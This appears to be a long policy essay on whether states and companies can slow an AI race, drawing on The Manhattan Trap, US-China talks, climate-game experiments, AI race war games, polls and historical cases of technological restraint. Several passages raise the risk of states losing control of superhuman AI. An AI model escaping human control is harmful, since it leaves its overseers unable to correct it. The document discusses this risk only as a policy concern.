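Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same fear of attack but reach a different conclusion. They accept, without trying to prove, what supporters of a race believe, including that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. They argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race.

Supporters must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation and improved military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains.

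But if both assumptions are true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for a project of the necessary size. Or the rival might think it can still win, but then the race is close and victory is uncertain.

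Even if a state avoided war, it could lose control of its AI system, because capabilities that rise suddenly enough to defeat a superpower are also the hardest to control. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have power over their own country that democratic checks probably couldn't contain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, so states could avoid the race if they could verify each other's restraint.

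This is a good answer to anyone who wants a crash programme for military supremacy, but many supporters of racing want less. The Action Plan aims for economic growth and influence over standards, and a country can want those without expecting a decisive weapon. If superintelligence brought large but gradual advantages, a rival would have little reason to start a war over it, and the trap would be much weaker. The case for racing whatever the risks would also be much weaker, because a country that came second could catch up.

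The argument is weaker on verification. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked before under those conditions. But private companies are building towards superintelligence in the same data centres that serve their customers. Inspectors could still count chips, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

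The proposals in *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both require states to see into each other's data centres, the first to check that an agreement is being kept and the second to know what to threaten. A threat doesn't require the other state to sign anything, but a mistake does more harm than it would under an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on *The Manhattan Trap*, adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan, the centre of AI chip production, more likely to turn into a war.

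### "If we stop, China will not"

The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would keep going and overtake it. This is a good reason not to slow down only if China would in fact keep going, it could catch up before the slowdown ended, a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown was meant to reduce, and there was no workable agreement for both countries to slow down together.

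China would probably keep going if the United States slowed down alone or set the terms. The state newspaper China Daily called American executives' appeals for moderation a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Some engineers at Chinese companies told Mint that the danger seemed remote because they were still behind.

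Whether China could catch up in time depends on the size of the American lead and on how fast China would progress without new American models to learn from. If China is 12 months behind and would progress at half its usual speed, a complete American stop could last 24 months before China drew level. If the lead is only four months, the stop could last eight. Trump puts the lead at a year or more, but it could be closer to the four-month lag of open models, many of which are Chinese. The half-speed figure is a guess, but it has some support, because American companies report that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones.

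Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab and the AI research institute GovAI, writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She finds most of the advantages attributed to China irrelevant to a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian argues that without an agreed figure, "get ahead first" can always be used as an objection to slowing down.

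American officials' statements support her view. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. In May the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If being ahead is a reason not to slow down, and the talks would end if the United States fell behind, it is hard to see when it would agree to a joint slowdown.

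At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi nevertheless approved a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The dialogue was to cover shared testing methods and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Such a commitment would also be harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer thought before acting.

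None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. They are consistent with a stag hunt, in which both countries would prefer to slow down together but don't yet trust each other, and equally consistent with a race in which both only want fewer accidents. An American offer of a slowdown that didn't preserve the US lead would be a better test. China has so far rejected only proposals that would preserve that lead, so its refusals don't show how it would respond to such an offer.

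## Experiments, war games and surveys

No government or large AI company has yet had to respond to a serious offer of a joint slowdown, so their past conduct can't show what they would do. Researchers have instead had people face simulated versions of the choice in experiments and war games, or asked them in surveys what they want.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

The best-known experiment comes from research on climate change. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, half the group's money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending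 on their group, and they knew this probability from the start.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing, in a group that fails, keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. So paying is clearly worthwhile only at 90%. At that risk, five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%. The other five failed even though success would have left everyone much better off. Most of them missed the target only narrowly, so their members had paid almost the full amount needed and then usually lost the rest of their money.

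These players knew exactly how much was enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of not knowing this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

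Groups that know the threshold for disaster can usually coordinate to stay on the safe side of it. When groups don't know it, cooperation collapses and disaster is almost guaranteed, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarizes several experiments. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation far less than uncertainty about the threshold.

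The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has bought 149 chips, one more chip costs a player €1 and saves that player €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, another chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5-cent payment, so the buyer spends €1 to get 20 cents. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so uncertainty turns something like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

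If the possible thresholds span w chips, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only when w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in a second set of experiments, published in 2014. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never did when it was large.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, and guesses vary widely. A company that holds back for a month therefore bears the whole loss from the delay, while everyone shares the small reduction in risk. If the experiments are a good guide, finding out where the danger begins would increase cooperation more than further warnings about how bad a disaster would be. Even a vague threshold helps a little, since groups cooperate more with one than with none.

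Students playing for €40 are a poor substitute for companies and states, though it isn't clear whether the results make cooperation look too hard or too easy. Companies and states have lawyers, inspectors and years to negotiate, which should make cooperation easier. But a student who refused to pay only saved some money, whereas an AI company that refuses to slow down may also win the market. The students also had no reason to doubt that the danger in the game was real, while many people in AI think the danger from AI is remote or imaginary.

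Two later experiments made the game somewhat more realistic. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players who could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects did better, although communication had no effect on committed free riders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), by Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, groups elected someone to play for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who paid too little and left the fair players to make up nearly all of the difference. A government that bargains hard over AI may therefore be doing what its voters want, but hard bargaining works only as long as the other side is willing to do more than its share.

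### War games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the AI race. Two teams of players represent states, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and can take up to two policy actions, which it invents itself and may keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly AGI.

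In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8–12 players. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

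The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams did reach agreements to slow down, usually after a government stepped in, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain. Someone stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets in nearly every game. Late in the game, a losing state often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, because it expected to lose its independence otherwise. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts this kind of attack. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States.

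Games also tended to go better when the teams paused before AGI to check that their systems were safe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be unrealistic.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The facilitators also judged how safe each team's AI was. If a facilitator believes that hasty development is dangerous, hasty teams will tend to meet with disasters, and the finding that pauses prevent disasters will partly reflect that belief. The facilitators wrote up only 17 of the 43 games at the time and relied on memory for much of the rest. Most of the players were Westerners, including those who represented Beijing.

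The players' choices are better evidence than the outcomes, because the rules didn't require anyone to lie or steal. Even so, players who know that a game is about an AI race will probably race. The games are most useful for finding problems that an agreement would have to solve, such as theft and a losing state's fear of being dominated, but they provide little evidence of how likely those problems are.

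### What AI researchers believe

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023, about 15% of those invited. In one question, they were asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

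A median of 5% is not reassuring, because in Jones's model of a one-off risk it is about the most a society should accept in return for 10% growth if γ is 2. But knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation, and the researchers' disagreement suggests that most of them are guessing. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although most wanted more safety research.

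Survey results depend as much on who answers as on what they know. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was about 50%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

### What the public wants

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of US adults are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% are more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

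Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". In February, a Pew survey included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Even so, 63% said "too quickly", while fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll said the pace was right or too slow. So the wish for a slower pace doesn't seem to come from people who have no opinion but feel obliged to give one.

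Support for a complete stop depends much more on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults in late September, offered four options for the pace of development. Earlier that month, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico about a pause, as reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Two groups that campaign for limits on AI have also run polls. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, and the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* in June 2026.

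| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Which of four options comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, in The Blaze | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds do |
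| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled? (agree or disagree) | 82% agree |

Many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown if they can have one. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to produce high figures, because people like to agree and the questions don't mention any drawbacks. Some questions make one answer the obvious choice. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred to rush and risk mistakes. Quinnipiac's four-option question is probably the fairest in the table, since it lets people choose a middle course. Its results suggest that about three in ten Americans want to stop for now and nearly half want to slow down.

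Competition with China complicates public support for slowing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted AI development to slow down, very few wanted it to stop completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters had to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development.

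Superhuman AI isn't most people's main worry either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Banning only superintelligence would not address many of these worries.

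American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gallup found that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear AI more (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Demand for restraint may therefore be weaker in some of the countries whose cooperation an agreement would need.

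### How people use AI and how they vote

Americans are using AI more but liking it less. In Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026), 31% said they interacted with it several times a day or more, up from 22% sixteen months earlier, and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. People can sincerely tell pollsters that they worry about AI and still use it, because giving up a chatbot would deprive them of a useful tool and have almost no effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence. They can also want today's models without wanting much more powerful ones. But their use of AI suggests that they would resist a restriction that took away the tools they already have.

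Votes are a better test, because voters have to weigh AI against other concerns. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent tens of millions of dollars supporting industry-friendly candidates before the November 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

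The success of the safety groups is weak evidence that voters want restraint. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and a group that supports likely winners will have a good record whether or not voters care about its cause. The campaigns were also largely about jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Those objections could slow AI development by making data centres harder to build, even if the people raising them never think about superintelligence. But a company could overcome them by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else.

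The elections showed that the industry's money can't guarantee it a friendly Congress. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump, who opposes a slowdown, would still have to sign any bill. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

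## Whether useful technologies always get built: evidence from long lists of cases

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but that may not matter if useful technologies get built whatever people want. Technological determinists believe that technologies appear in roughly the same order regardless of anyone's choices. Their opponents point to technologies that some people wanted but nobody built. Both sides argue mostly from lists of examples, which can mislead.

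### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, someone usually takes the next step soon, and often several people do so at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. AI seems to fit the pattern. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

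The sociologist Robert Merton considered such coincidences normal in science and thought it was one-off discoveries that needed explaining. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 multiple discoveries in 1922 and that Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

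Isolated societies also converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out streets in grids, and had tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people gave up some technologies because they lost little by doing so, at least in the short term. Countries can manage without nuclear power because coal and gas are good substitutes. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so one generation of abstaining from it proves little. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology,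 but they think governments can't forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they put AI in that class.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture: unless research and development "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A neglected capability might arrive by an indirect route, or general progress might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. For example, if a forbidden project costs $10 billion and the price halves every two years, it will cost about $10 million after twenty years. A ban that applies to a few giant companies today might then have to restrain thousands of small ones.

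The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult ever to develop, or if people never developed an important one even though research continued. It doesn't specify when or in what order capabilities will arrive, or what people will do with them. Someone could accept it and still think a moratorium could last for centuries.

### What simultaneous invention shows

If Bell had died in childhood, the world would probably have had the telephone at about the same time, because Gray was also working on one. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that it makes little difference if one inventor holds back, but it is much weaker evidence about bans. Nobody had forbidden Bell or Gray to invent the telephone, and an American law against telephones would have applied to both of them. Whether such a law would have worked depends on how often inventors break bans or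 avoid them by working abroad, and lists of multiple discoveries don't record that.

The lists also don't show how common multiple discovery is because, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, their compilers never surveyed discoveries in general. Clancy tentatively estimates, in figures Potter summarises, that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next ten years. At a constant 8% per decade, the chance of reinvention within a century would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. These figures may understate the chance that someone else would have made a discovery if the first discoverer hadn't, because people have little reason to reinvent something that is already public. The chance is presumably also higher when thousands of people are pursuing the same goal, as with AI.

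Useful inventions don't always come quickly, either. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, the technologies behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to stop penicillin during those eleven years, so economic incentives may be weaker than determinists assume.

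The argument from isolated societies has exceptions too. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but he replies that people could have pushed the carts. A determinist could answer that the region did eventually adopt wheeled transport, since Mexico City is full of cars today.

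Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a middle position. He thinks that if history ran again, the timing, sequence and details of technologies could be very different, but the major ones would probably appear eventually in some form. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it means restraint could still delay a technology for a long time.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas's survey on Verfassungsblog covers the widest range of cases. It gives six causes of long delays, most of which don't involve restraint.

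| Cause of delay | Example | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving | No |
| Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England | No, because Parliament hadn't banned them |
| Local taste | Electric cars, which lost their early popularity in the United States | No, because buyers preferred petrol cars |
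| Government policy | A 250-year ban on firearms in Japan | Yes, if it happened |
| Political infighting | India's nuclear weapons and early Soviet long-range missiles | Doubtful |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, which lost attention and money to other kinds of AI | No |

Maas also lists projects that people deliberately dropped or never pursued, and these are better evidence. They include most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, an early Soviet version of the internet, and French hovertrains. The list also includes a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think". DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing.

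These projects ended for many reasons, including cost, doubts about whether they would work, and quarrels between institutions. Maas thinks that worry about risks, treaties or public opinion was the real reason in only a few cases, and he doesn't suggest that DARPA acted out of fear of AI.

Grace, who also led the largest survey of AI researchers, argues that restraining technology is common. She lists ten areas in which she thinks concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed valuable work, including fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drug development. She describes the list as guesses, and wonders whether some of the weapons on it aren't useful anyway.

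She also points out that economic incentives can't make a technology inevitable if it would hurt the people who build it. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world, its builders have no economic reason to make it, though they might still do so by mistake. But developers disagree about the danger, and one who expects to succeed still has an incentive to go ahead.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has looked for cases that pass a stricter test. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, an actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and have given it up over harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. A government that gave up a profitable technology to protect foreigners would pass. A company that drops a product because it costs too much wouldn't, nor would an army that rejects a weapon because it might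 kill its own soldiers. In one way the test demands more than restraint of AI would, because anyone who lost control of a superhuman AI would be among its victims. But AI Impacts also includes dangers that the decision-maker doesn't believe in, and many AI developers don't believe in the danger from superhuman AI.

The group has investigated very few cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list it last updated in October 2023, has only three, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

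- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, in the countries that rejected it, would have been worth $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, would have been worth $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the covid-19 pandemic.

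Another eleven entries, from airships to nanotechnology, are only plausible cases that the group hasn't investigated.

None of the three investigated cases clearly contradicts Barnett and colleagues. Other power stations can replace nuclear ones. Much of the value of geoengineering is decades away, and a country that paid for it would share the benefit with everyone else. The vaccine trials come closest, because their benefits would have been large and immediate. But the ethics boards that hold up such trials wouldn't have received those benefits, and slower, ordinary trials produced vaccines anyway.

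### Missing records and unworkable projects

A list of abandoned technologies can't show how often restraint happens, partly because unbuilt technologies leave few records. Suppose that people propose 100 technologies, build 70 and abandon 30. Records survive of 95% of those they built, or 66.5 on average, but of only 30% of those they abandoned, or 9. A historian who relied on the records would conclude that people abandon

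9 / (66.5 + 9) ≈ 12%

of technologies, when the true figure is 30%.

The count also has to exclude projects that could never have worked. If half of the 30 abandoned technologies were unworkable, people showed restraint in 15 out of 85 workable cases, or about 18%. The 12% in the records is still too low, though by much less. If five-sixths were unworkable, the true figure would be 5 out of 75, or about 7%, and 12% would be too high. Removing unworkable projects from the records without allowing for projects missing from them would also give the wrong figure. If half were unworkable, it would leave 4.5 cases of restraint out of 71, or 6%, about a third of the true figure.

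These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The error could go either way, so neither side can use the lists to say how often restraint succeeds. But a single solid counterexample in the lists would still refute the claim that useful technologies always get built.

Finding a solid case of restraint means working out why people stopped, which is often difficult. Maas warns that when a state gives up a weapon because of its risks, people later assume the weapon would never have worked. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, since officials who cancel a failing project may prefer to say they did it on principle.

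### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The 250-year firearms ban is Maas's only example of government policy causing a delay. It would be an impressive example, because guns offer an obvious military advantage and Japanese armies had already used them in large numbers. The popular version of the story comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637, under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled until the 1860s.

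Japanese historians reject this account, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. Villages on Shiiba mountain, with 955 households, had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

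The authorities mainly controlled who could carry swords in public and whether people used weapons on each other. A decree of 1588 had ordered peasants to hand over all their weapons, including guns, but it was mostly about swords, which marked a person's class. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. Villagers checked who should have a gun, and in one case refused to renew a man's permission because they thought him selfish. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that they wouldn't shoot at each other, even during most uprisings.

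In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026) describes guns in this period as anything from tools to ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them. The shogunate did restrict gunmaking. In Sakai, a centre of the trade, production fell from thousands of guns a year in the mid-seventeenth century to a few hundred at most by the century's end. Flintlocks had reached Japan by 1643, but they never replaced the older matchlocks. But the country was at peace, so few people had a pressing reason to want more or better guns. Japan therefore limited the production and use of guns when it had little to lose by doing so, which is a much less impressive example of restraint than giving them up would have been.

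Enomoto suggests that Perrin's story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Supporters and opponents of gun control have both gone on to repeat it, although Japanese historians have been arguing against it since the 1980s. One bad example doesn't discredit the rest of Maas's survey. But people kept repeating this well-known story for decades after specialists had rejected it, so the entries that nobody has investigated deserve little weight until they are checked.

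### Delay and prevention

Drago complains that the inevitability argument is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody built wasn't decisive, or that somebody will build it later. The first half of this complaint is a little unfair, since people can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it would bring benefits. The second half is right, because without a deadline, no amount of successful restraint could count against the argument. But supporters of restraint can't prove that they have prevented anything permanently either, since even a fifty-year-old ban could collapse.

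Whether restraint prevents a technology or only delays it depends in practice on whether people go on wanting it. A moratorium restrains people who would still like to build the technology, and it may get harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. Restraint lasts more easily once a substitute has removed most of the reason to build. People can create substitutes deliberately. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. Barnett and colleagues say that bans hold where good substitutes exist, so by their own reasoning a delay could become permanent if someone used the time to develop one.

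A temporary delay can still be worthwhile. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, also accepts technological determinism, but points out that some ice has stayed frozen on its way downhill for more than a million years. How an inevitable outcome comes about also matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. *Human agency at stake*, another reply, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them.

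Grace thinks that people who worry about AI too often treat temporary delays as worthless. A delay's value depends on how people use it. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one version of Bostrom's launch model, a ten-year delay would reduce it to about 17%. Without the research, it would still be 50%, and more than a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died during the delay.

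## Case studies: nuclear, biological and other weapons

For some weapons, historians have letters, committee reports and treaties that show why people gave them up, which lists of abandoned technologies rarely do. Weapons are also a demanding test of restraint, because a state that gives one up may later face an enemy that has it.

### Physicists who tried to keep fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to restrain nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In the early 1930s he thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons that hit other atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with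 a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's reaction was unworkable and found secrecy alien to science.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

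By mid-March the Columbia group and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The French group published its findings. The Columbia group sent off its papers the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, but then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked the delay but went along with the majority.

Szilard's friends worked out a scheme that took account of scientists' desire for credit. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Only the French had not agreed.

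In early April, Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He believed in open science, and his team thought that nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons. As far as they knew, the proposed pact came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If someone else published first, they might lose funding for reactor research. A press release had also misled them into thinking that Americans had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split uranium nucleus released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

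A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors, and Fermi, after losing his temper, agreed to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for reactors. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a finding that pointed towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, with authors eventually getting credit for the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published about fission, without any order from the government.

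The scheme was much like the one that had failed a year earlier. But France was now collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a scheme six months before. Breit also held a position at the National Academy of Sciences, which gave editors more reason to trust him than the French had had to trust Szilard.

German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany also decided in 1942 that a bomb would take too much effort, so a better reactor material might not have led to one. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and correctly warned Stalin that they must be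 working on a bomb. The physicists had restrained publication, but the secrecy then protected an American bomb project.

### Races against rivals that were behind

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. This was roughly true, but at about this time the German authorities decided not to attempt an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb.

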